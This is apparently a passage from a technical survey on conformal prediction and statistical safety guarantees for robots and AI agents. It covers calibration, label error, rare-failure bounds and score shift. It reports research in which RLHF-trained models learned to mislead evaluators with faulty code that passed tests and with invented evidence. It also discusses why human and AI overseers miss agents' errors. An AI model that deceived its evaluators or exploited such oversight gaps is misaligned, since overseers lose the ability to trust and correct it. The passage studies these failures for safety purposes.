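A stricter error level can make this worse. Reducing ε lowers the cut-off, so the robot keeps every option it kept before and may add dangerous ones. This shrinks the first term of the inequality but may increase the second. In the bowl example, a cut-off of 0.43 would keep only the plastic bowl, at 0.44, while the cut-off of 0.21 also keeps the metal one, at 0.41.

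Safe labels also leave open what happens after a refusal. KnowNo relies on the person to supply an unlisted action, and someone who has just ordered the metal bowl into the microwave may well repeat the order, as the operators in SayDo do. The robot therefore needs a rule about which orders it may refuse even after a person has confirmed them. Alt suggests that a person overriding a refusal might have to acknowledge the specific hazard rather than give a general reassurance.

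In medicine, too, a set may contain the true diagnosis while the system still selects a harmful action, as Li and Yu (2026) note in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*. They tested systems that use a set of possible diagnoses for a chest X-ray to choose an action. A method that balanced coverage against general decision losses recommended no action for 4.68% of patients with a disease. Adding a specific penalty for harmful actions in probable severe cases reduced this to 0.54%, while the average decision loss, on a scale specified by experts, rose from 0.391 to 1.181. The tests used past images and modelled decisions, so they don't measure how patients would have fared.

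Another solution, proposed in *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026), is to build a calibrated set of possible situations, called worlds, instead of a set of plans. Suppose an agent remembers that a folder holds only temporary files. In one world that is still true, and in another someone has since turned it into a shared folder. The agent may delete the folder only if deletion is safe in every world that remains in the set. Otherwise it looks for more evidence, such as who owns the folder now, or leaves the decision to someone else.

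If the set contains the true world, the chosen action is safe in it, so harm and coverage can't occur together. The second term is zero by construction, and the probability of an unsafe action is at most α. This assumes that the system thought of the true world in the first place. If it fails to do so with probability β, the bound becomes

P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, that is 14.5%. In a simple simulation with α = 0.05, an agent that acted on the most plausible world took unsafe actions in 41.2% of episodes, compared with 2.6% for SafeCommit. The simulation always included the true world among the candidates and specified which actions were safe in each one. In a real kitchen, someone would have to supply that knowledge.

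Conformal risk control, which Yu and colleagues use to limit harmful episodes, bounds harm directly. An engineer can also calibrate on unsafe actions instead of correct ones. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that must avoid spilling a bottle. For each recorded spill, the method takes the short sequence of movements that caused it and computes the spill probability a learned simulator would have predicted. A backup controller takes over when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, which is set low enough that a new spill-causing sequence goes undetected with probability at most α. The engineer needs a sample of real spills to calibrate this threshold.

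## Can an average bound rule out rare, severe failures?

Suppose a robot's prediction sets contain the correct plan on 95% of tasks. Nine tasks in ten are harmless, and on those the sets always contain the correct plan. The rest involve heat, blades or chemicals, and the sets contain the correct plan for only half of them. The average coverage is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the marginal guarantee holds. Over 1,000 tasks, the sets miss the correct plan 50 times, all among the 100 hazardous tasks.

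A group that makes up a share g of tasks can have a miss rate of up to ε/g, because the average dilutes its misses, as Rahman and colleagues found among the fields of a tool call. With ε = 0.05, a group that makes up one task in twenty could have no coverage at all. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

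Coverage need not be this uneven. Ordinary calibration applies one threshold to every task, so the evenness of coverage depends on whether the model's scores differ between groups. If the correct plans for hazardous tasks tend to get higher scores (lower probabilities), more of them fall beyond the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if the scores are similar, coverage will be nearly equal without special effort. KnowNo came close to its target on safety-critical scenarios, which suggests that its scores did not differ much there.

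### Why coverage can't hold for every input

It would be better to have 95% coverage for each particular input. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no method can achieve this usefully without assumptions about the data. In the version given by Angelopoulos and colleagues, inputs vary continuously, so no exact input is likely to occur twice. Suppose a method guarantees, for every possible distribution of tasks and essentially every input x, that

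P(the set contains the correct answer, given input x) ≥ 1 − ε

Then for every input x and every answer y, however absurd,

P(the set for x contains y) ≥ 1 − ε

With five options and ε = 0.05, each option would be in the set at least 95% of the time, so the sets would contain at least 4.75 options on average. The robot could also satisfy the guarantee by ignoring its data and keeping all five options 95% of the time and none the rest of the time.

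To prove this, we take any x and y and change the world slightly. Each task now has a small probability w of being exactly x, with y as its correct answer, and otherwise tasks arrive as before. In the altered world, the correct answer for x is y, so the set for x must contain y with probability at least 1 − ε. But the calibration data will almost always be the same in both worlds. With 400 calibration tasks and w equal to one in a million, the planted task has at most a 0.04% chance of appearing among them. In the original world, then, the set for x must contain y with probability at least 1 − ε − 0.0004. Since w can be as small as we like, that probability must be at least 1 − ε.

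The uninformative sets occur in every such world, even those with no unexpected errors, because the method must allow for errors that its data don't reveal. Further assumptions can avoid this, for instance that similar inputs have similar errors. The theorem doesn't formally apply to text descriptions of scenes, which aren't strictly continuous, but much the same problem arises because a calibration set will rarely contain the same description twice.

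Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, its miss rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. They proved that no method can do substantially better. If the requirement covered subgroups as small as 1%, the overall coverage would have to be 99.95%, and a robot would probably ask for help with almost everything.

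### A separate threshold for each group

The problem becomes much easier if the engineer names the groups in advance. Group-wise calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, sorts the calibration tasks into groups and computes a threshold for each group from its own scores. Exchangeable tasks remain exchangeable within a group, so the usual proof gives each group its own coverage guarantee. In the opening example, this would raise coverage on hazardous tasks from 50% to at least 95%. The engineer could also require 99% coverage for hazardous tasks alone.

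The groups can depend on the correct answer as well as the input. For example, a robot could have a separate threshold for "an option not listed here", which would guarantee coverage on the tasks where all the model's suggestions are wrong. A robot that acts alone is certain to make a mistake on those tasks.

Each group needs about 1/ε calibration tasks, or at least 19 for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the method keeps every option, so the robot always asks for help. That may be a sensible default for a rare and dangerous kind of task, but it becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the scene contains a flame or a child, define 1,024 groups, which together need at least 19,456 calibration tasks for 95% coverage. This approach also provides no separate group for a hazard that nobody anticipated.

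Even when a group has the minimum number of calibration examples, its coverage remains uncertain, because the threshold varies widely from one small sample to another. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a classifier that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. With a coverage target of 90% and 10 images per calibration set, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. Theory predicts about 20%, because the threshold is then the largest of the ten scores, and the chance that all ten come from the lowest 85% of scores is 0.85¹⁰. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared.

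One criticism of conformal prediction is that people promote it as valid for calibration sets of any size, when a hospital would calibrate only once. This criticism applies less to KnowNo, which has 400 calibration tasks and a stricter error level. But if only 10% of those tasks are hazardous, a separate threshold for hazardous tasks would be based on just 40. For 95% coverage, that threshold would be the 39th smallest score, and about 8% of such calibration sets would give less than 90% coverage on hazardous tasks.

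In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman finds mistakes on both sides of this debate. Enthusiasts wrongly describe conformal sets as personalised measures of uncertainty, while some sceptics overlook group-wise methods.

An engineer can also test for uneven coverage after calibration. Comparing groups directly takes many labelled tasks per group, and the result depends on how the groups are defined. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, instead train a classifier to predict from the input whether the set will contain the correct answer. If coverage is 95% everywhere, no classifier can beat a constant prediction of 95%. A classifier that beats it has found inputs with higher or lower coverage. The test gives only a lower bound on the unevenness, because the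 classifier can miss a pattern and is likely to if the dangerous inputs are rare.

### How many clean tasks a small bound takes

Even where coverage is uniform, the number of calibration tasks limits how small a failure rate anyone can certify. Conformal risk control counts the new episode as harmful, so the lowest rate it can certify from n tasks is 1/(n + 1), even if none of them involved harm. With 400 tasks this is 1/401, or about 0.25%, and a budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 tasks. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) specifies that when no threshold meets the budget, the method falls back on the most cautious setting, which for the kitchen robot means asking about everything, and which has to be safe enough by itself.

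*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes the same worst loss at every threshold, even though the worst loss may be much smaller at cautious thresholds. Its refinement can help when losses come in degrees, but it offers little for a yes-or-no harm, because the worst loss is 1 wherever harm remains possible. If exactly one of 401 tasks ends in harm when the robot acts alone, and the tasks arrive in random order, there is a 1 in 401 chance that the harmful one comes last, after 400 clean ones. An engineer whose rule is to let the robot act alone after 400 clean tasks therefore accepts that risk, whatever formula they use.

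The conformal figure is an average over calibration sets. A confidence bound on the tested system's harm rate requires more data. If each trial independently causes harm with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 400 clean tasks the bound is 0.75%, three times the conformal figure. A bound of one in a million requires about three million clean trials. At one minute per task, that is 5.7 years of continuous operation, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

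| Harm rate per task | Clean tasks needed for conformal risk control | Clean trials needed for a 95% upper bound | Chance of at least one harm in 1,000 independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 300 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 3,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 30,000 | 9.5% |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million | 0.1% |

### Risk over many tasks

The last column of the table matters because a robot does more than one task. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting through 1,000 independent tasks without harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Plaut and colleagues apply the same multiplication to the steps of a single run. Keeping the chance of any harm in 1,000 tasks below 1% requires a rate of about one in 100,000, and demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 trials without harm.

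*CORA* gives a 1% limit on harmful autonomous actions as an example setting a user might choose. An agent at this limit would do harm about once in every hundred actions, which is a lot for something that operates a person's phone. Even tiny rates become noticeable in large deployments. If 10,000 robots each did ten tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would mean a harmful task about every ten days.

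These probabilities assume that failures are independent, but robots that run the same model may share a fault. In the extreme case, a harm rate of 0.1% could mean a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 tasks end in harm and a 99.9% chance that none do. The expected number of harmful tasks is still one, but a disaster on that scale may be much worse than a thousand separate accidents spread over several years. A coverage guarantee can't distinguish independent failures from shared ones because it concerns one new task at a time. Neither can CARB, which adds up harm within an episode but averages across episodes.

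### Clean records for multi-step agents

Few evaluators can run three million trials, so some divide a rare event into more common steps. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested whether language models could complete dangerous tasks with several milestones. They ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at each milestone. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models failed every run. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues calculate how much assurance such a record provides.

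If all 40 attempts at each milestone fail, the success rate at each is at most 8.8% at 97.5% confidence, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 0.025. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Testing the whole task directly would take about 61,000 attempts, all of them failures, to support the same bound.

A deployed agent may try a task repeatedly, and the risk depends on how much progress it keeps after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts at individual milestones the agent can make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record allows 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, the same record allows only 10. For B attempts at k milestones, each with a small success probability p, the risk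 is roughly B × pᵏ with a full reset and (B × p)ᵏ/k! when the agent keeps its progress.

The gap widens with the number of attempts. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts at four milestones, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean runs if the agent is fully reset and 16 million if it keeps its progress. Many language agents save files and notes as they work, so the 16 million figure may often apply.

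Multiplying the probabilities also requires the strong assumption that the success rate measured from a prepared state is an upper limit on the agent's success rate in deployment after every possible history. A limit that holds only on average isn't enough. Suppose that in 1% of deployments a leaked password lets the agent pass both steps of a two-step task, and that otherwise it passes neither. Fresh tests of each step would show a 1% success rate, and multiplying gives 0.01%, but the true risk is 1%. If nothing limits how steps can depend on one another, dividing the task gains nothing over testing it whole. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the clean runs don't test this assumption. They also cite work by Højmark and colleagues in which milestone-based estimates were sometimes lower than the agent's actual success rate on the full task.

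### Failure rates for regulators

Aviation standards allow a critical function such as flight control at most one failure per billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the AI system's real failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound were low enough. Levy and Perl argue that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, require safety without defining acceptable risk in numbers.

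By the rule of three, showing through operation alone that a system fails at most once per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one system. Aviation engineers instead inspect requirements, code and design, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that a neural network's weights are hard to inspect this way.

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) avoids the long wait for a failure by extrapolating. It makes random small changes to an input, such as an image, and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer for each changed input. It then fits a normal distribution to these values and uses the tail to estimate the probability of a failure, even if no sample failed. The very small probability it reports therefore comes from the assumed shape of the tail.

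Language models often violate that assumption when the changes are typing errors, which invalidates the formal guarantee. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of exact counts in two comparisons, but the true values were around 94%. Accuracy at that level is little help in assessing events with a probability of one in a billion. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic inputs and so certify an unsafe system. They add that the certificate covers nothing outside the tested conditions.

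A further step averages the results over many inputs and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how rare failures are. Reducing that margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion inputs. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system but don't certify a real one. Their proposal to make a public authority state the acceptable failure rate in advance would be useful with any method of measurement, not just RoMA.

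### Writing severity into the loss

Conformal risk control can weight failures by severity. An engineer could assign a loss of 1 to a bowl in the wrong bin and 1,000 to a fire, then bound the expected loss per task. The threshold would depend mainly on the most severe failures. *CHOIR* (2026) uses this approach to predict the severity of injuries in road crashes, weighting each missed severity level by its cost. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) keeps the average severity of a language model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 3, within a set limit.

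This is a better target than plain coverage, but rare events still require as much data. If the worst possible loss is B, the calculation has to include a loss of B for the new case, so the smallest expected loss it can certify rises from 1/(n + 1) to B/(n + 1). With 400 tasks and B = 1,000, that is about 2.5 per task, even if nothing went wrong during calibration. An expected loss of 2.5 is compatible with a fire on 0.25% of tasks, which is the same limit as before because the weight of 1,000 cancels out.

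A single limit on average loss also doesn't distinguish frequent minor harms from rare severe ones. An average loss of 1 could mean a misplaced bowl on every task or a fire on one task in 1,000. Someone who finds fires intolerable needs a separate limit for them, but that limit can also be too weak when the harm is rare. CHOIR's separate guarantee for deaths bounds the probability that a crash is fatal and that the prediction set also omits that outcome. If one crash in 200 were fatal, the system could miss every death and still meet a 0.5% limit. The method also needs a finite maximum loss, which is hard to set for a catastrophe.

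Some methods bound the worst outcomes instead of the average. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. If one task in 1,000 causes a fire with a loss of 1,000 and the others cause no loss, the average loss is 1, but the CVaR for the worst 5% is 20, because it averages the loss over only 50 tasks. In a 400-task calibration set, however, the worst 5% is only 20 tasks, which will almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million accident. The guarantee also requires the same assumptions as standard conformal risk control, including exchangeability.

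In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) do not assume exchangeability. Their method adjusts to losses as they occur and brings the CVaR of the actual losses to the target in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the data. They tested it on investment portfolios and on toxic text from language models, where a system can take a loss and correct itself. Like other long-run guarantees, this one allows harm early on, so it is much less useful when the harm can't be undone.

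## Who decides which plan was correct?

Every calibration method needs a record of which plan was correct for each task, and a person usually supplies these labels. The coverage guarantee applies only to the labels. If they are wrong, or record something other than what matters for a safety case, the robot can meet its coverage target and still miss the correct plan too often.

### Four standards of correctness

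A labeller might mark as correct the plan the user intended, the plan that seems right when read, the plan that turned out well when the robot tried it, or the plan an expert considers safe. These can all be different. Suppose a user asks the kitchen robot to heat cooked rice, left on the counter overnight, in a bowl with a gold rim. The model assigns a probability of 0.40 to microwaving the rice in that bowl, 0.30 to microwaving it in a plastic tub, 0.20 to frying it, 0.06 to throwing it away, and the remaining 0.04 to "an option not listed".

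| Standard | "Correct" plan | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's intention | Microwave it in the bowl | The user likes that bowl and has not thought about the rim | 0.60 |
| Approval of the plan as read | Microwave it in the tub | The labeller knows that metal can spark, but the description doesn't mention that the tub melts easily | 0.70 |
| Observed outcome | Fry it | In trials the rim sparked and the tub melted, while the person who ate the fried rice stayed well | 0.80 |
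| Expert's judgement of safety | Throw it away | Rice left out overnight can contain a toxin that heating does not destroy | 0.94 |

With a cut-off of 0.21, the prediction set contains the bowl and the tub. This set includes the correct plan if correctness is judged by intention or approval, but not if it is judged by outcome or expert safety. An engineer could calibrate to 95% coverage under any of these four standards and report the same figure.

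Ren and colleagues judge plans by the user's intention, which only the user knows for certain. But intentions can change while an agent works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people to use a web-browsing agent. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets, but the price of day tickets was different every day. The three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. None of them could have specified their preferred calculation beforehand, so a label recorded when the user gives the order may differ from what that user would call correct later.

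Outcomes depend partly on luck, even though they look more objective. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* gives the example of a doctor who sees a skin condition that is most often melanoma and acts accordingly, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. The doctor made a reasonable decision with the information available, but an outcome label would mark it as wrong. Even if psoriasis were more likely, testing for melanoma could be the better decision, because missing a cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary test. An outcome label also requires someone to carry out the plan, which is unacceptable if the plan might start a fire.

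An expert can judge a plan's safety without trying it, but may not know what the user wants. Labels that combine the user's wishes with a judgement of safety, like those of Liang and colleagues, are probably the most useful for a safety case, but they are also the most expensive to collect.

### What wrong labels do to the guarantee

Labellers also make mistakes in applying whatever standard the engineer chooses. Let η be the probability that a label differs from the truly correct plan under that standard. If the same labellers were to label the new task, the usual guarantee would cover their label with probability at least 1 − ε. The set can miss the truly correct plan only if it misses the label or the label is wrong. Therefore

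P(the set contains the truly correct plan) ≥ 1 − ε − η

If the prediction set misses the label on at most 5% of tasks (ε = 0.05) and 10% of labels are wrong (η = 0.10), the set is guaranteed to contain the correct plan with a probability of only 0.85. In the worst case, out of 1,000 tasks, the set misses a correct label on 50, and on another 100 it contains a wrong label but not the correct plan.

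An engineer who knows η can compensate by calibrating at a stricter level if η is small enough. To guarantee 0.95 with η = 0.10, ε would have to be −0.05, so the robot would have to keep every option. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) discusses a correction of this kind and warns that it may not be very useful, because the size of the error is hard to estimate.

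### Why random errors often do little damage

In practice, wrong labels often raise coverage. Einbinder and colleagues tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each image, which differed from the majority vote about 5% of the time, and checked how often the prediction sets contained the majority's answer. The target was 90%, and the bound above allows coverage as low as 85%, but actual coverage was about 93%.

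This happens because a randomly chosen wrong label is usually an option to which the model assigns a low probability. Its score is therefore high, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and all of them have higher scores than any correct label. To cover 95% of the labels, the threshold has to include every correct label and half of the wrong ones. If the mislabelled tasks are otherwise like the rest, the sets will contain the truly correct plan almost every time. However, the larger sets also make the robot ask many unnecessary questions.

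Some researchers try to remove this drawback. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) develops methods that adjust to label errors and so produce more informative sets. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a correction for thresholds that are updated during use, but it assumes that errors are spread evenly over the possible labels and that the engineer knows how common they are.

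### Errors that follow a pattern

People rarely make mistakes at random. In medicine, for instance, an annotator who sees few abnormal cases may label some of them as normal. Einbinder and colleagues simulated this using artificial data with ten classes, changing 5% of the labels by swapping labels between the rarest classes and the most common one. Coverage fell, but when the errors were spread evenly, it rose to around 94%, above the 90% target. They also prove that for any kind of label error, some way of scoring the options would reduce coverage.

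The most dangerous labelling mistakes are those the model shares. Suppose 10% of tasks are hazardous, and labellers choose the wrong plan on half of them because a danger is hard to see. The overall error rate η is only 5%. If the model overlooks the same danger, it might give the wrong plan a probability of 0.90. The score is then 0.10, so the task looks easy and does not raise the threshold. In use, the robot could carry out the wrong plan without asking on half of all hazardous tasks, even though the calibration data showed excellent coverage for them. A separate threshold for hazardous tasks would not help, because the engineer would compute it from the same labels.

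### When experts disagree

Sometimes no single label is right. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, point out that most datasets reduce several people's opinions to one label by a vote. The coverage guarantee then applies to the winning label. If three of five labellers choose the plastic bowl and two choose the metal one, a set with only the plastic bowl counts as fully correct, although it covers only 60% of their choices.

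Stutz and colleagues studied this with 1,949 cases of skin disease and 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible for each case, and a formula turned the rankings into a weight for each condition. A classifier calibrated to include the top condition in 73% of cases produced sets that contained, on average, only 62% of the experts' total weight. Some sets left out highly plausible conditions, and the researchers warn that a missed condition could be a cancer such as melanoma.

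To fix this, they draw labels at random in proportion to the weights and calibrate on those. In the bowl example, the calibration set would record the plastic bowl with probability 0.6 and the metal one with probability 0.4. One draw per case preserves the usual coverage guarantee of 1 − ε. Several draws per case give steadier results, but the proof then guarantees only 1 − 2ε. In the experiments, coverage still stayed close to 1 − ε. In the skin study, the method closed the gap, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

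The method is valuable for safety because a minority may notice something the others miss. If one labeller in five realises that the plastic tub will melt, a vote discards the warning, while random draws keep it a fifth of the time. But the guarantee still concerns expert opinion, so the method can't recover a danger that all five labellers overlook.

Even specialists using the same rubric disagree. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or quantitative social scientists with doctorates assessed the output of 280 runs of AI research systems without knowing which configuration produced it. Their average agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

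### Plans that are too hard to judge

Capable agents write software and carry out research that few people can check quickly, whereas anyone can tell a plastic bowl from a metal one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed how training can make a model's work even harder to check. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve. Their models had seven billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

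Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. After the model was trained, they approved more of its output, but the output was correct hardly more often. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs, and from 40.8% to 48.2% on answers when the reward came from general human preferences. The model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests, and to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. If labels for an agent's plans were wrong as often as the judgements of programs, a 95% coverage target would guarantee only about 49% coverage.

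Label error depends on the model being judged as well as the labeller. Training a model on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people don't notice, and people labelling a calibration set miss those same mistakes.

A more recent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested how well people catch errors in an agent's code when nothing draws attention to them. Thirty-six participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks but violated a requirement. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

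Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some may have noticed a defect but failed to repair it, so the results probably understate how many defects a labeller would detect. The high confidence is the greater problem for calibration, because an engineer can't find the bad labels by asking labellers how sure they are.

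Reading a plan carefully may not be enough either. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people judged whether the browsing agent's answers were correct, using different summaries of its work. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A labeller who approves a plan just from reading it relies on the same impression. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors.

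The engineer can estimate η by planting known errors in some of the plans and counting how many the labellers catch. This works for errors that someone can think of and plant, so it gives little information about mistakes that only the agent would make.

### AI judges as labellers

Using a language model as the labeller removes the limits of human time and attention, but the model's judgements also need calibration. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies nine conformal methods to AI judges that rate texts. Each method turns a judge's rating into an interval that should contain the true rating 90% of the time. For summaries, the paper takes the average of three people's ratings as the true rating, so the intervals measure how well the judge predicts human opinion. If all three people missed an error, a judge that caught it would appear wrong.

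The results were also weaker on harder material. On four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 examples each, one method's intervals, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, contained the human rating only 69% to 79% of the time. Another method's intervals contained it more than 95% of the time on all four sets, but they were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, so they ruled out very few ratings.

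*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of several judge models, because different models often give the same text different ratings. A judge gets more weight if it has agreed with the others in the past. A final calibration on human ratings restores the coverage guarantee. Without that step, the method would favour judges that share the majority's mistakes.

Such shared mistakes are common. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that using one model to check another assumes the two fail differently, and cites evidence that models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so as the models become more capable. Reading the models' internal activations instead of their text did not solve the problem, because the errors found this way were at least as correlated and harder to detect. Measuring the overlap usually requires correct labels,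 which the engineer lacks.

For conformal calibration, a judge that makes the same mistakes as the planner is worse than one that makes more mistakes at random. Random mistakes raise the threshold, so the robot asks more questions than it needs to. Shared mistakes keep the threshold low, so the robot may proceed without asking even when its plan is wrong. AI judges are therefore most useful where a program, a measurement or a careful human audit can check a sample of their labels.

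### The person who answers the robot

People have a second role after calibration, when they answer the robot's requests for help, which KnowNo assumes they do without error. If h is the probability that a task fails because the person chooses wrongly from a set that contains the correct plan, then, as long as the robot can carry out its plans,

P(task completed correctly) ≥ 1 − ε − η − h

With ε = 0.05, η = 0.10 and h = 0.03, the guarantee is 0.82.

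The size of h depends on how people use the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers two extremes. A perfect verifier recognises the correct option whenever the set contains it, and a random guesser picks each option in the set with equal probability. Suppose a stricter error level raises coverage from 90% to 98% but doubles every set from two options to four. The verifier's success rate rises from 90% to 98%, while the guesser's falls from 45% to 24.5%.

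A user who is asked "which bowl did you mean?" can almost always answer correctly, because the question is about the user's own wishes, but someone who has to choose between four ways of changing a database may be closer to guessing. KnowNo's experiments mostly involved questions like the one about the bowl, so they offer little evidence about how well people would answer a more capable agent's questions.

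People may also read marginal coverage as a guarantee about the particular set in front of them, a mistake that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* compares to researchers' misreadings of confidence intervals. A user who believes a set has a 95% chance of containing the right plan has little reason to look outside it, even on a kind of task where coverage is only 50%.

Attention varies as well. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched their agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. Some people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less once an agent had proved reliable. Their experiment suggests this can happen quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failure the automatic checks had exposed,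 but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the effect is real, a robot that seldom fails will get less careful answers on the rare occasions when they matter.

Better presentation has not yet solved this. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. An engineer who wants a figure for h therefore has to measure it under working conditions, for example by adding questions with known answers to those the robot really needs to ask.

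## What happens when the agent's scores shift after calibration?

Even with perfect labels and attentive users, the threshold is based on the scores the agent's model gave on one set of tasks at one time. The model's scores can shift after deployment, even if the agent doesn't deliberately change its behaviour, because new kinds of task arrive, a developer updates the model, people adapt to the agent, or other agents' messages enter its context.

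### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, put a limit on the loss. Imagine swapping the new task with the i-th calibration task, which makes no difference if the tasks are exchangeable. Otherwise, let d_i be the total variation distance between the distributions of the scores before and after the swap, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

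P(the prediction set contains the correct option) ≥ 1 − ε − (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / (n + 1)

Coverage falls short of its target by at most the average effect of such a swap. The bound holds no matter how the data are generated.

Suppose a tenth of the robot's new tasks are of a kind that the 400 calibration tasks never included, and the rest are like the old ones. If the tasks are independent, each d_i is at most 0.19, so the general bound guarantees only about 76% coverage for a 95% target. This simple case allows a tighter guarantee of at least 85.5%, because nine tasks in ten keep their 95% coverage. But the general bound also applies when the tasks drift gradually or depend on one another.

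Because the loss is subtracted from coverage, it increases misses proportionally more when the target is strict. A shift that lowers coverage by three percentage points raises a miss rate of 10% to 13%, but it raises a miss rate of 0.1% to 3.1%, which is 31 times as many misses.

The distances are measured between scores, so a change in the tasks that doesn't affect the scores doesn't weaken the guarantee. For example, a robot that moves to a kitchen with different wallpaper may keep its coverage. But an engineer usually can't calculate the distances in advance, and Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage on new tasks that are nothing like the old ones.

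One method handles gradual drift by giving recent calibration tasks more weight. If each task counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it, the loss of coverage k tasks after a sudden change is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 tasks and 5 after 300. The method therefore needs a steady supply of newly labelled tasks. On Australian electricity data with a 90% target, weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%.

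### Updates to the model

Coverage can fall even if the tasks stay the same and the model makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the cut-off is 0.21, and the model gives a wrong plan a probability of 0.60 and the correct plan 0.30. Both are in the prediction set, so the robot asks. An update then makes the model more confident, and the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.10. The model's first choice hasn't changed, so its accuracy is the same, but the set now contains only the wrong plan, so the robot carries it out.

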